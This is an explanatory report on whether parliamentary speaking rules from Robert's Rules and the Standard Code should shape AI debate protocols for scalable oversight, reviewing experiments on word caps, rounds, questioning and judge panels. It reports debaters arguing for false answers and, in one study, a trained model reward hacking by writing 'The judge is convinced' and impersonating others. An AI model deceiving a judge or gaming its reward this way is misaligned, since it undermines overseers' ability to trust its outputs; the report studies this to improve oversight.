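# Should parliamentary speaking rules structure AI debate for scalable oversight?

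## What is being compared

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either reads the argument and picks an answer. Debate is a method of scalable oversight, the study of how people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise AI systems that are more knowledgeable or capable than they are. Whoever sets up a debate has to decide how much each side may say, in what order they speak, and when they stop.

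Deliberative assemblies, whose members discuss a proposal and then vote on it themselves, faced the same decisions long before computers existed. Their answers are in manuals of parliamentary procedure, and the two relevant here are the American manuals Robert's Rules of Order and the Standard Code of Parliamentary Procedure. Whether a designer of AI debates should borrow from them depends on what each rule is for and whether a debate before a judge has the same need.

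### The oversight problem and AI debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed the method, sorts tasks by how much guidance a person can give. In the easiest tasks, a person can do the task and the system learns by copying. In harder ones, such as making a robot do a backflip, a person cannot do the task but can recognize a good result. In the hardest, a person can do neither, because the answer is too complicated to follow or has a flaw too subtle to spot. A second system could point out the flaw, but the person may be unable to tell whether the alleged flaw is real. The first system therefore needs a chance to reply, and the second a chance to respond to that reply.

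Debate turns this back-and-forth into a game:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements (together, the transcript) and decides who wins.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each plays to win.

The paper's example of an instruction for the judge is to choose the debater who "said the most useful true thing". A turn is one uninterrupted contribution, and a round is one turn from each debater. The game is mainly a training method. Copies of a system play against each other, as Go programs do, and the reward for winning shapes how the system behaves. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

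The case for debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater that cares only about winning does best by telling the truth, and the judge can rely on the outcome even in matters beyond the judge's own knowledge. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as something to be tested by experiment in each setting. They also offered an analogy from complexity theory, in which alternating turns let the judge settle harder questions than it could alone. The game helps the honest side because a debater needs to expose only one flaw in what the opponent has said and can ignore the rest.

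A game from the paper shows how this should work. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, can see a photograph that the judge cannot, and they debate whether it shows a cat or a dog. They may say anything and draw rectangles on a blank background. Each may also show the judge one pixel of the photograph, which they cannot fake. Alice says, correctly, that the photograph shows a cat, and Bob says it shows a dog. Alice draws a small rectangle and says that the cat's green eye is at its center. Bob cannot admit this, so he says that the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of it. Alice answers that a blade of grass would also put green at the top or bottom of the thin rectangle, and Bob has to explain that as well. The argument narrows to a single pixel that Bob cannot plausibly explain, and Alice wins by revealing it.

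The limit of one pixel restricts Alice less than it might seem to. If she names a wrong color, Bob can reveal his own pixel to prove it, so if he doesn't, he has in effect agreed with her. The exchange is the authors' illustration, but they also played the game informally, with people as debaters, and found lying extremely difficult among skilled players.

"AI safety via debate" reports one formal experiment, which used images of handwritten digits instead of language. A judge program trained to recognize the digits from six random pixels got 59.4% right. When an honest debater and a liar took turns picking the six pixels, the judge sided with the honest one on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. In these debates, the liar had to name a false digit before play began. When it could leave the lie open and adapt it as the pixels appeared, the six-pixel result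 fell to 74.4%. Recognizing digits is very different from judging contested questions in words, and the paper raises the concern that a human judge might hold on to a false belief whatever the second debater said.

In the original game, the debaters choose their own answers and may give the same one. The digit experiment assigned sides to test whether the honest debater wins, and some later experiments also assigned sides.

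### Does debate help a weaker judge?

A judge may do well after a debate only because they heard from someone better informed. Researchers therefore compare debate with consultancy, in which one system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. If judges do no better with two debaters than with one consultant, the debaters' opposition has added nothing. A consultant that must defend an answer it would not have given is a weak baseline. Open consultancy is a fairer test because the consultant chooses which answer to argue for.

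Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, describe the earlier results as uneven. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped when the debaters had evidence hidden from the judge, while Kenton and colleagues (2024) found weak effects or none when the judge could see all the evidence. The judges in the 2026 experiments could also see all the evidence, and debate helped some weak judges a good deal and others not at all.

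The study tested whether a weaker model can label a stronger model's answers as right or wrong accurately enough for the labels to serve as rewards in training. The stronger model, as proposer, answered 976 programming problems or 120 abstract grid puzzles. In open consultancy, it then argued for its answer without an opponent. The judge asked no questions because questions had made no significant difference in preliminary runs. In debate, the same model also played a critic, which agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the two argued for two rounds. The weaker model then judged the answer. Judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages how well they identify right answers and wrong ones, so a judge cannot score highly by approving everything.

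| Debater | Judge | Task | Change from consultancy to debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, neither was true. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20B and found that it had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of them under consultancy, but in only 16–31% after a critic had spoken. Instead, it only summarized the critic's view as testimony.

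In the successful pairings, what the debaters said after their openings rarely changed the judge's verdict. When the judge saw only the proposer's answer and the critic's opening, it reached the same verdict as after a full debate 94–99% of the time. This gives some reason to doubt that elaborate speaking rules would help. However, five pairings are a small sample, the critic was free to agree with the proposer, and the experiments measured the quality of labels without training a model on them. Longer exchanges might still be useful in training.

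### How an assembly decides

An assembly acts on motions, which the 1915 edition of Robert's *Rules of Order* defines as proposals that the assembly take a certain action or express certain views. To speak on a motion, a member needs the floor, the right to address the meeting while everyone else stays quiet (apart from a few urgent interruptions, such as a complaint that someone is breaking the rules). The chair, an impartial presiding officer, decides who gets the floor.

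A script for beginners from UC ANR, the agriculture and natural resources division of the University of California, shows how a club makes one decision. A member stands and says "Madam President". The president answers with the member's name, which gives that member the floor, and the member moves that the club host a bake sale. Another member says "Second". Seconding needs no permission and means only that a second person wants to discuss the idea. Its stated purpose in the 1915 rules is to avoid spending time on something only one person favors. The president repeats the motion to the meeting and opens debate. Members then argue for or against the sale, each after getting the floor. When nobody else stands, the president calls for the ayes and then the noes, and announces which side has won and whether the club will hold the sale. The parliamentarian Jim Slaughter, in *Handling of a Motion*,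 gives the same six steps for the current edition of Robert's Rules.

Debate cannot start until the president repeats the motion. *We have answers*, on the manual's official site, explains that the motion then belongs to the assembly and no longer to the member who made it. That member needs the assembly's consent to improve the wording, or to drop the motion when the argument goes badly. Making the liar name a false digit in advance had a similar effect in the digit game.

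The judge in an AI debate does the job that members of an assembly do when they vote, although the chair looks more like a judge. The chair rules on who may speak and whether a motion is in order, and the members decide whether the motion is a good one. Except in committees and small boards of up to about a dozen people, the chair makes no motions, stays out of the debate, and votes only in a ballot or when that one vote would affect the result. Under the 1915 rules, two members together can usually appeal against the chair's choice of speaker. In an AI debate, the software that runs the exchange does the chair's job, passing the turn from one debater to the other and enforcing the limits.

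### The two manuals

Henry Martyn Robert, a US Army officer, published the first version of Robert's Rules in 1876. Despite the word "parliamentary", the book is mainly for ordinary organizations. More professional associations, fraternal organizations and local governments use it than any other manual, according to *The official authority*, a page on the book's official site. The current edition is the twelfth of *Robert's Rules of Order Newly Revised*, released in September 2020, according to *The new editions* on the same site. The 1915 text is useful because it explains why a rule exists, but it is not the edition in force.

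The Standard Code began with Alice Sturgis, who set out to rethink parliamentary procedure, and it was long known as the Sturgis Standard Code. The American Institute of Parliamentarians, in *Parliamentary Authorities*, now lists a second edition under the institute's own name, although Sturgis's book had already reached a fourth edition under the old title. *Updated Parliamentary Authority* (Egbert and Armstrong, 2024), a report to the American Medical Association, dates the new edition's changes from January 2024. The association's bylaws require it to use the current edition, so its officers had to review each difference. Several of the differences concern how an assembly limits or closes debate. Neither manual appears to have a newer edition.

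Both books supply default rules. The law and an organization's own bylaws and special rules override Robert's Rules. The medical association kept some of its own customs when it adopted the Standard Code. A designer who adopted only some of a manual's rules would be doing what assemblies already do.

### The rules at issue, and who would carry them over

This report compares the parliamentary rules that limit how much a speaker may say, decide who speaks next, and end debate. AI debate has needed all three kinds of rule from the start. In the summary by Irving and colleagues, the debaters "take turns making short statements up to a limit", which sets an order, a length and a stopping point. Much else in the parliamentary manuals, such as quorums, elections, minutes and the discipline of members, has no counterpart in an argument between two AI systems.

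Nobody appears to have argued in print that AI debate should adopt parliamentary rules in full. A few authors have connected Robert's Rules with AI for other purposes. *Speculating About Multi-user Conversational Interfaces and LLMs* (2024) suggests that a conversational program could chair a meeting of people, since chairing is mostly interpreting what they say and responding according to the rules. Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, design a public formula for choosing which arguments each voter sees before an online vote. They place it near the tradition of Robert's Rules, which they describe as structuring "who may speak to what rather than who is right". Neither proposal involves two AI systems arguing before a judge.

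The closest proposal borrows from a different institution. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *suggestions for improving debate protocols in ai safety*, recommends American policy debate, a school and college contest in which two teams of two give timed speeches before a judge. Its author hoped that the contest's rules would stop AI critics from saving their best argument for the last turn. (Some contests of this kind go by the name "parliamentary debate". They are not parliamentary procedure: the speakers are there to persuade judges, and no assembly decides anything.)

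Two former competitors who had run experiments on AI debate were unconvinced. David Africa replied that such contests reveal more about how debate fails than about what it can do, since contestants learn to talk very fast or misuse buzzwords when judges reward it. Ethan Elasky, who co-authored the 2026 experiments, pointed out that theorists treat AI debate as a search through a tree of arguments too large to write out, whereas human contestants must present their whole case at the start. Africa also warned that additional roles and rules would need good justification because they could make a protocol harder to analyze and weaken the benefit of training a system against itself, a warning that applies equally to rules taken from an assembly.

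## How a judge differs from a deliberative assembly

Africa's warning puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to add a rule to AI debate. Whether they can justify a parliamentary rule depends largely on who argues and who decides. Members of an assembly argue with one another and then decide together, while in an AI debate two participants argue and a third decides.

### Speaking and deciding

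When members of an assembly vote to end a debate, they silence themselves along with their opponents. AI debate has no counterpart to this two-thirds vote, because the debaters have no vote and would use one to win if they had it. Instead, either the designer fixes the end in advance or the judge decides when to stop listening.

Judges can take part in a debate without arguing. In the interactive debates of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), the judge could ask the debaters clarifying questions after each round. Similarly, under *Art. VII. Debate*, the 1915 manual's chapter on speaking, merely asking a question does not count as one of an assembly member's speeches.

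Elasky and colleagues distinguish debate before a judge from methods in which several models discuss a problem in turn and then take a majority vote. Those methods are often called "debate" too, which can obscure the difference, but their models both speak and vote, as members of an assembly do.

### The right to be heard

Under *Art. VII. Debate*, every member has a "fundamental right" to have each question fully discussed before the assembly disposes of it. Robert (1915), in *Robert's Rules of Order Revised for Deliberative Assemblies*, also called the equality of members a fundamental principle. He objected to proxies, which let one member cast another's vote, because debate is of little use when one member may hold more votes than all the others combined. In an AI debate, the judge holds every vote, and argument is useful because this sole voter knows less than the speakers.

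A debater has no comparable right. Its turn is useful only insofar as it informs the judge, and how useful it is depends on the judge. Experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer, Greig and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge's verdicts to train debaters. In the shorter format, one debater, Alice, argued and the other, Bob, replied. In the longer format, Alice also answered Bob. The extra turn helped more when the researchers weakened the judge, raising the weakened judge's accuracy nearly to the level the standard judge reached without that turn. A designer can use evidence like this to add or remove turns without wronging either debater.

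Equal allowances may still make sense, but for another reason. The designer does not know which debater is right, so giving one a larger allowance would favor that debater's answer before the judge had heard the case for it.

### Changing sides and changing the question

Members of an assembly can change their minds during a debate and speak accordingly. The only exception is the member who made the motion, who may vote against it but may not argue against it. Any member can also propose an amendment. Under the 1915 rules an amendment counts as a new question, so members who have used up their speeches on the motion may speak again. The motion that passes may be one nobody had in mind at the start.

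Debaters with assigned sides have none of this freedom. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, forbade their debaters to concede. They also made each debater argue from a consistent general position, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift toward the same view in different words. An assembly would call that drift a compromise, but in the experiment it would have left the judge with nothing to choose between.

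A protocol that assigns debaters fixed opposing sides does not need a rule that renews speaking rights after an amendment, and it cannot use the debaters' agreement as its stopping condition. But the opposition does not have to be fixed. A protocol that lets the critic agree with the proposer, as Elasky and colleagues' does, could end early when the two have nothing to dispute.

### Proper decisions and correct ones

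If a club votes to hold a bake sale, the decision stands because the members followed their rules, even if the sale loses money. Having a rule therefore matters more than its exact content. Robert's example was the motion to postpone a question indefinitely, which ranked high among motions of its kind in the US Senate and low in the House of Representatives. He thought it was much more important for an assembly to settle the motion's rank than to choose any particular one.

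Robert did not regard a vote as evidence of fact. He wrote that a vote to accept a treasurer's report does not endorse the accuracy of the figures, and that only an audit can assure the assembly of that. When an assembly tries one of its members, the accused may bring witnesses and question opposing witnesses, then leaves the room while the other members deliberate. But those members need only be morally convinced of the charge. Robert gave the example of a notorious pickpocket, whom a society could expel on reputation alone, although no civil court could convict on it.

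A judge in an AI debate, like an auditor, gives a verdict that is right or wrong however fair the exchange was. A designer can therefore run debates on questions with known answers and keep the speaking rules that produce fewer errors. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, show how target error rates can determine even the length of an exchange. In their protocol, a person checks one model's claim piece by piece, with no opposing debater. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed. The designer requires the chance of accepting a false claim to be at most δ and the chance of accepting a true claim from an honest model to be at least 1 − γ.

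More checks catch more false claims but also reject more true ones, because each check gives a true claim another chance to fail through a poor answer or a human mistake. Suppose that each check passes a false claim half the time and a true one 98% of the time, regardless of earlier results. After n checks, a false claim survives with probability 0.5ⁿ and a true one with probability 0.98ⁿ. A designer willing to accept up to 5% of false claims and reject up to 15% of true ones can use five to eight checks. Four would let through 6% of false claims, and nine would reject 17% of true ones. An assembly could not derive its limit of two speeches this way, because it has no target error rate.

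A designer can also rerun a debate. An assembly's nearest equivalent is reconsideration, which reopens the debate and leads to another vote, according to Participedia's *Robert's Rules of Order*. But most of the voters will have heard the first debate. A model judge can start each run with no memory of the last, and a designer can give a second group of people the same arguments in the opposite order. A meeting's rules have to be fair to both sides in a single debate. If judges favor whoever speaks first, a designer can average the results over both orders instead of having to find one that is fair.

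### A test for each rule

These differences suggest testing any parliamentary rule by whether the purpose it serves in an assembly also applies before a judge. A rule may secure equal rights, protect a minority, save time or inform the vote, and many do more than one of these. With two debaters and a single judge, there are no equal rights to secure and no minority of voters to protect. Saving time still matters, and the purpose of the debate is to inform the judge.

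Robert applied much the same test to assemblies. He wrote that rules of procedure exist to protect the minority and that most of them have little use when there is no minority to protect. He also relaxed them for small groups. In a board meeting of up to about a dozen people, members may speak as often as they like and without waiting for the chair to recognize them, because formalities that a large assembly needs "would hinder business in so small a body". In committees, he also barred motions to limit or close debate.

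An AI debate usually has three participants, like a very small committee, but it may need a speaking limit that such a committee can do without. Committee members have a job to finish together, while each debater gains only by winning and will speak at unlimited length if that helps.

Passing the test does not settle the details of a rule. The need to save time supports limiting the length of speeches, but not the specific ten-minute limit in the 1915 rules. A rule that fails the test may still be worth keeping, because long-used rules may do some good beyond their stated purpose that nobody wrote down. AI debates are easy to repeat, so anyone who suspects such a benefit can look for it by running debates with and without the rule.

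### Troubles common to both

The case for borrowing parliamentary rules is strongest where meetings and AI debates fail in the same way. Robert thought it necessary "to restrain the individual somewhat" so that an assembly could do its work, and a debater that tries to win needs at least as much restraint.

Human judges tire, just as members of an assembly do. Carro and colleagues held their debaters to 100 words a turn to keep people's attention. Zhang and colleagues capped the number of rounds for the same reason, and they treat a person's reliability in checking as dependent on effort, expertise and the difficulty of the check. A model judge does not tire, but long transcripts still cost money to process.

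One speaker can also dominate. In a meeting, a talkative member uses up time that others wanted, so a limit on speech length protects the other speakers. In an AI debate, the opponent always gets its turn, but a limit still helps the judge, because a long argument can bury the one point that matters or win because some judges favor length.

Repetition is a problem in both assemblies and AI debates, but the assembly's remedy does not suit AI debate. Under the 1915 rules, nobody may speak a second time on a question while a member who has not yet spoken wants the floor. This brings in new speakers, but according to Participedia, it also means that a member who has just spoken may never get to answer a rebuttal. An AI debate has no new speakers to bring in, and a debater's second turn is valuable mainly because it can answer the opponent's first.

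Some debater misbehavior has no obvious precedent in a meeting, where a club member could hardly get away with impersonating the president. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a model trained to argue without an opponent learned to insert remarks such as "The judge is convinced" and to impersonate others in the exchange.

### People and models as judges

How much a debate can inform the vote depends on the judge. Carro and colleagues compared human judges with model judges weaker than the debaters. For ten scientific and technical developments, they wrote 100 pairs of opposed statements, one true and one false. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable.

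Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements, and neither had evidence that it could hide from the judge. Each debater had three turns. Both wrote simultaneously and saw only the arguments from earlier rounds. Every debate was then presented in both orders, which made 200 in all.

A judge may give the right answer after a debate because they knew it beforehand. To control for this, the researchers asked human judges two questions in advance. The first was a general question, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, and the researchers used the answers to split the judges into two roughly equal groups, those who held the correct belief and those who didn't. The second was the debate question itself, which the judges answered again afterward. The five experiments with people had 507 participants, each of whom saw one debate or one consultancy.

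Among the 92 people who judged alone and answered the same question before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. About 21% switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4% switched from right to wrong. Among the 80 people in the consultancy experiment, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy after debates, when people who reported at least 75 were right 74% of the time.

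Debate did more than consultancy to correct people's mistakes, but the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve. Afterwards, 53 of 92 people in the debate group and 39 of 80 in the consultancy group were right, a gap too small to distinguish from chance in samples of this size. In another experiment, people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

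The model judges presented a different problem because they often knew the answer already, probably from their training data. The researchers tested them first without an assigned belief and then with an instruction to hold a particular general belief, which was correct in half the cases and false in the rest. The table gives the percentage of right answers before and after debate, with an asterisk for statistically significant changes.

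| Judge | No belief given | Belief given by instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 → 90.4* | 51.5 → 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 52.5 → 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 50.3 → 60.1* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.9 | 53.8 → 60.9* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 79.0 | 52.3 → 50.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4 → 62.8 | 53.1 → 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2 → 58.6 | 63.1 → 43.8* |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 → 47.5* | 44.2 → 39.8 |

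The averages hide opposite effects. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 86% to 99% when it held the correct general belief, but lowered it from 17% to 6% when it held the false one. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a smaller version of the same pattern, so debate reinforced both models' initial beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro became more accurate with either belief, though its accuracy still reached only 20% with the false one.

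Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief. This would explain why model judges also benefited in the study by Khan and colleagues, where the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. The small open models may have been unable to evaluate the arguments, and Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debaters to learn much from them. The instructions could also have confused the models by asking each judge both to answer from its assigned belief and to revise that belief if the arguments were strong enough.

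The results show that a speaking rule can be useful for one judge and pointless for another. If a model can already answer the question correctly, an extra turn adds little, and a model doesn't need a limit meant to hold a person's attention. The results do not show that people are better judges. Without an assigned belief, every model except Gemma finished with a higher score than the people did.

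### Panels of judges

AI debate separates arguing from judging, but a panel of judges combines them, since its members can argue with one another and then vote. One reason to use a panel is that judges who make different mistakes can outvote each other's errors. Condorcet worked out the arithmetic in his jury theorem of 1785. If three judges err independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right 65% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority does worse than a single judge, at 35%.

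Carro and colleagues simulated voting by sorting participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three afterward and counting what each majority would have been. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each answer by the person's confidence raised the final figure to 65.3%. Most of the improvement came from the debate itself. Single judges had reached 57.6%, so voting may have added about five points, but the groups also included people from other experiments, so the comparison is rough.

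Other participants discussed the debate before giving a final answer. They met in a chat room in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator who acted much like a chair, opening the session, encouraging everyone to contribute and closing it after three to ten minutes. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When one person joined two models, the person's accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

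Panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies gained nothing from discussion either. In panels of three, 50.5% of judges were right after the debate and 50.0% after discussing it. When the researchers required the panel to agree on one answer, the proportion of correct decisions fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. They counted the 4% of panels that failed to agree as wrong, which could account for much of the fall. There was still clear pressure to conform, since 54% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5% of those in the majority.

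Panels that combined different models with different demographic profiles did better. In mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers changed the models and the profiles together, so the experiment doesn't show which one helped. Going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference in any format. Robert also wanted a committee of inquiry to include every party in the assembly, but his reason was that its opinion would then carry more weight.

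A panel brings back some of an assembly's purposes, but only among the judges. The debaters still have no vote and no right to be heard. When judges discuss the case, one can dominate and a majority can wear down a minority, so there is a reason to ration speech and protect dissent. That reason is accuracy rather than fairness to the dissenter, because a judge in the minority may be right, and the panel loses that information if the judge gives in. On the evidence so far, a secret ballot taken right after the debate, before the judges talk, may be the most useful procedure for a panel to borrow.

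Equal voting is harder to justify. Robert's objection to proxies would also apply to giving confident members more votes, yet doing so produced the most accurate human panels. A panel that exists to find the right answer can weight votes this way if confident answers are more likely to be correct. But the model judges that Carro and colleagues had given a false belief were less confident when they answered correctly than when they repeated the false belief.

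## Limits on how much each side may say

### Two speeches of ten minutes

Under the 1915 edition of Robert's Rules, a member may speak twice on the same question on the same day, for up to ten minutes each time. Under *Art. VII. Debate*, a member may not make a second speech until everyone who wants to make a first one has done so. On an appeal against the chair's ruling, each member may speak only once. Exceeding these limits requires the assembly's permission, by a two-thirds vote without debate. The current edition keeps the limits of two speeches and ten minutes.

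Robert wrote that the limit on speeches should vary with circumstances and that his own "will usually answer in ordinary assemblies". Two-thirds of the members can raise or lower it for a particular question. A bare majority can loosen it by going into committee of the whole, where the entire assembly discusses a question under a committee's freer rules. In Congress at the time, a representative could speak once, for up to an hour, while a senator could speak twice in a day at any length.

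The fourth edition of Sturgis's Standard Code sets no limit on the length of a speech and relies on the chair to keep speakers to the subject. Members can impose a time limit by a two-thirds vote. Limiting debate is one of only three motions that need such a vote, according to the HSU Academic Senate's *Brief Resume of Parliamentary Rules from Sturgis*, a summary of that edition. Robert's Rules, by contrast, limits speeches by default and requires a two-thirds vote to let a member speak longer.

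Robert's default is easier to carry over to AI debate because the software running it can easily count words. The Standard Code's default works only if the chair can recognize when a speaker has strayed from the subject, which is harder, especially when the debaters understand the subject better than anyone supervising them.

### From members to sides

Robert's Rules give each member equal speaking time, so the side with more members can speak for longer. If 30 members of a club favor a motion, 10 oppose it, and everyone uses both ten-minute speeches in full, the supporters get 600 minutes, the opponents get 200, and the debate lasts more than 13 hours.

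With one debater on each side, the cap of 20 minutes per member becomes a cap of 20 minutes per side, or 40 in all. The House of Representatives already had a rule that allotted time by side, which is a closer model for AI debate than the ordinary limit on members. If members voted to end debate on a proposal that nobody had yet debated, the rule still guaranteed each side 20 minutes.

The condition on second speeches also has less effect when there are only two debaters. It makes the first debater wait until the second has spoken. After that, neither is waiting to speak for the first time, so the rule no longer determines who goes next. A designer who wants the debaters to keep alternating needs a separate rule.

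### The caps that AI debates use

A time limit does little to restrict a program that can produce pages of text in seconds, so designers usually cap the words in a turn and the number of rounds. (Michael and colleagues (2023) counted characters instead of words.) The table compares two such protocols with Robert's limit.

| Rule | Limit per turn | Turns per side | Total per side |
|---|---|---|---|
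| Robert's Rules, one speaker on each side | 10 minutes | 2 | 20 minutes |
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | 150 words | 3 | 450 words |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | 100 words | 3 | 300 words |

At 130 words a minute, 20 minutes of speech is 2,600 words, nearly six times what Khan and colleagues allowed. Their accuracy figures are a poor guide to current judges because the experiments are old and used models such as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1. But Khan and colleagues tested several kinds of limit and explained their choices.

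*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. One debater had to defend the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. GPT-4-Turbo judged correctly 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after consultancy and 48% with no help. Human judges were correct 88%, 78% and 60% of the time, respectively.

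Debaters could quote the story to support their arguments, and a program marked each quotation as verified if its words matched the text. Quotations counted toward the 150-word limit, so quoting more left less room for commentary.

### Why cap the length of a turn?

Khan and colleagues adopted strict word limits because model judges favored longer arguments, even when they were worse. They noticed the problem when they had a second model criticize a debater's draft so that the debater could improve it. The revised arguments won more often, but they were also much longer, and the researchers could not tell whether they won because they were better or because they were longer. They then held a tournament and told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words. The debaters' ratings rose with the number of words.

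After that, they asked debaters for 100 words and rejected any argument shorter than 70 or longer than 150. Models often missed the target, and Claude sometimes overshot by 70 words, so the software generated several candidates for each turn. If too few candidates were valid, it shortened the long ones.

The minimum length has no equivalent in Robert's Rules, where a member may stop after one sentence. It makes sense if the judge rewards length, because a maximum alone would still let one debater write several times as much as the other. Even the range of 70 to 150 words allowed one argument to be twice as long as the other. A designer worried about this bias should probably try to make the two turns equally long.

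The cap also made the comparison with consultancy fair. Two debaters with 150 words each per round produce at most 900 words over three rounds. The consultant got 300 words a turn so that debate could not outperform consultancy simply by giving the judge more to read.

Length seems to have mattered less for human judges. One preliminary experiment compared arguments of 80–110 words with arguments of 300–350 words. Human accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% across this and the other experiments in which GPT-4 models debated and the judge asked no questions. Each experiment used different questions, so the range is only a rough check on the effect of length. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, 56% found longer arguments easier to judge and 38% saw no difference. These results are some evidence against very tight limits when people judge, since they may need the explanation of how points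 connect that a 100-word argument leaves out.

### How many rounds?

The two-speech limit in Robert's Rules would give an AI debate two rounds, which would have been enough for the model judges in experiments by Khan and colleagues. Their debates ran for up to six rounds, and model judges did best after one or two. GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate throughout, but weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round.

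The researchers used three rounds anyway. Their debaters wrote simultaneously, so they could not criticize each other's arguments until the second round or answer those criticisms until the third. When debaters take turns within a round, the second speaker can reply at once, so the same exchange takes fewer rounds.

The reason extra rounds hurt is unclear. Each round added as many as 300 words, so the weaker judges may have struggled with the transcript's length, regardless of its content. Khan and colleagues suggest that the debater with the wrong answer became more persuasive over time. Yet when they had GPT-4-Turbo score possible arguments for each round, the wrong side's chances fell as the debate went on.

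Other experiments also disagree about whether extra turns help. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found no benefit from them, but a third turn helped in the 2026 training experiments, where it was the first debater's only chance to answer its critic. By the sixth round of a longer debate, the debaters may have few points left to answer.

An extra turn also helps only if the debater has something useful to add. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly. Often it left out a passage from the story that would have settled the question. With more space, the debater might have included it, but debaters were already wasting space by repeating quotations from earlier rounds.

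### Separate allowances for evidence

Khan and colleagues also tried debates made up only of quotations and debates with none. The model judge was most accurate when given only quotations and least accurate when given only arguments. Arguments mainly helped the debater with the wrong answer, who could use them to explain away the evidence. The researchers kept both quotations and arguments because people find a bare list of quotations hard to follow.

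There is a case for capping evidence and argument separately, with a generous limit for material the judge can verify and a tighter one for commentary. Parliamentary rules do not make this distinction, so reading out a document counts against a member's ten minutes just as giving an opinion does. The main risk is that a debater can mislead the judge by quoting accurately but out of context, so the opponent needs enough words to supply the context.

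### Who pays for a question?

Under the 1915 rules, members question the speaker through the chair, and the speaker may refuse to be interrupted. If the speaker agrees, the interruption comes out of the speaker's ten minutes rather than the questioner's time. Without the right to refuse, opponents could use up the speaker's time with questions.

In the interactive debates run by Khan and colleagues, debaters had to answer the judge's questions in their next turn. Human judges were exactly as accurate whether or not they could ask questions, while model judges did worse when GPT-4-Turbo questioned the debaters. The human result surprised the researchers, because a judge who can ask questions can direct the debate to whatever is still unclear.

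Under Robert's Rules of Order, time spent on questions comes out of the speaker's time, which would work badly in AI debate. If a judge asked one debater three questions and the other none, the first would have less time to argue, perhaps only because its case was harder to follow. But if answers didn't count against the limit, a debater could use them to continue its argument. A designer who allows questions can avoid both problems by setting a small, separate allowance for answers.

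Debaters can also question each other without using up either side's turns. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a protocol in which the software saves a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy does not know which part of the argument the debate has since turned to, so it cannot tailor its answer. If the answer contradicts the debater, the opponent can quote it to the judge. This is meant to stop a debater from making a vague claim and choosing its meaning later.

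### Equal limits and unequal burdens

The main objection to a speaking limit is that the same allowance can be enough for one side and far too little for the other. Suppose a debater presents an argument with 50 steps, all of which have to be right, and one is wrong. The opponent's reply has room to check only five. An opponent who knows where the error is can point it out in one speech, but one who doesn't can only pick five steps at random, with a 10% chance of including the wrong one.

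A second speech raises the opponent's chance of finding the error to 20%, and five speeches would raise it to 50%. Giving both sides more room does not help, because if both allowances double, the first debater can present 100 steps and the opponent can check ten, which is still a 10% chance. Repeating the debate on the same argument helps, but slowly. If the opponent picks five steps at random each time, it takes seven debates to have a better-than-even chance of finding the error and 22 to have a 90% chance.

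A failed search for an error tells the judge very little. Suppose the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one error, and five random steps then turn out to be correct. This always happens if the argument is sound, but it also happens 90% of the time if it contains an error. The judge should then put the probability that the argument is sound at 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%.

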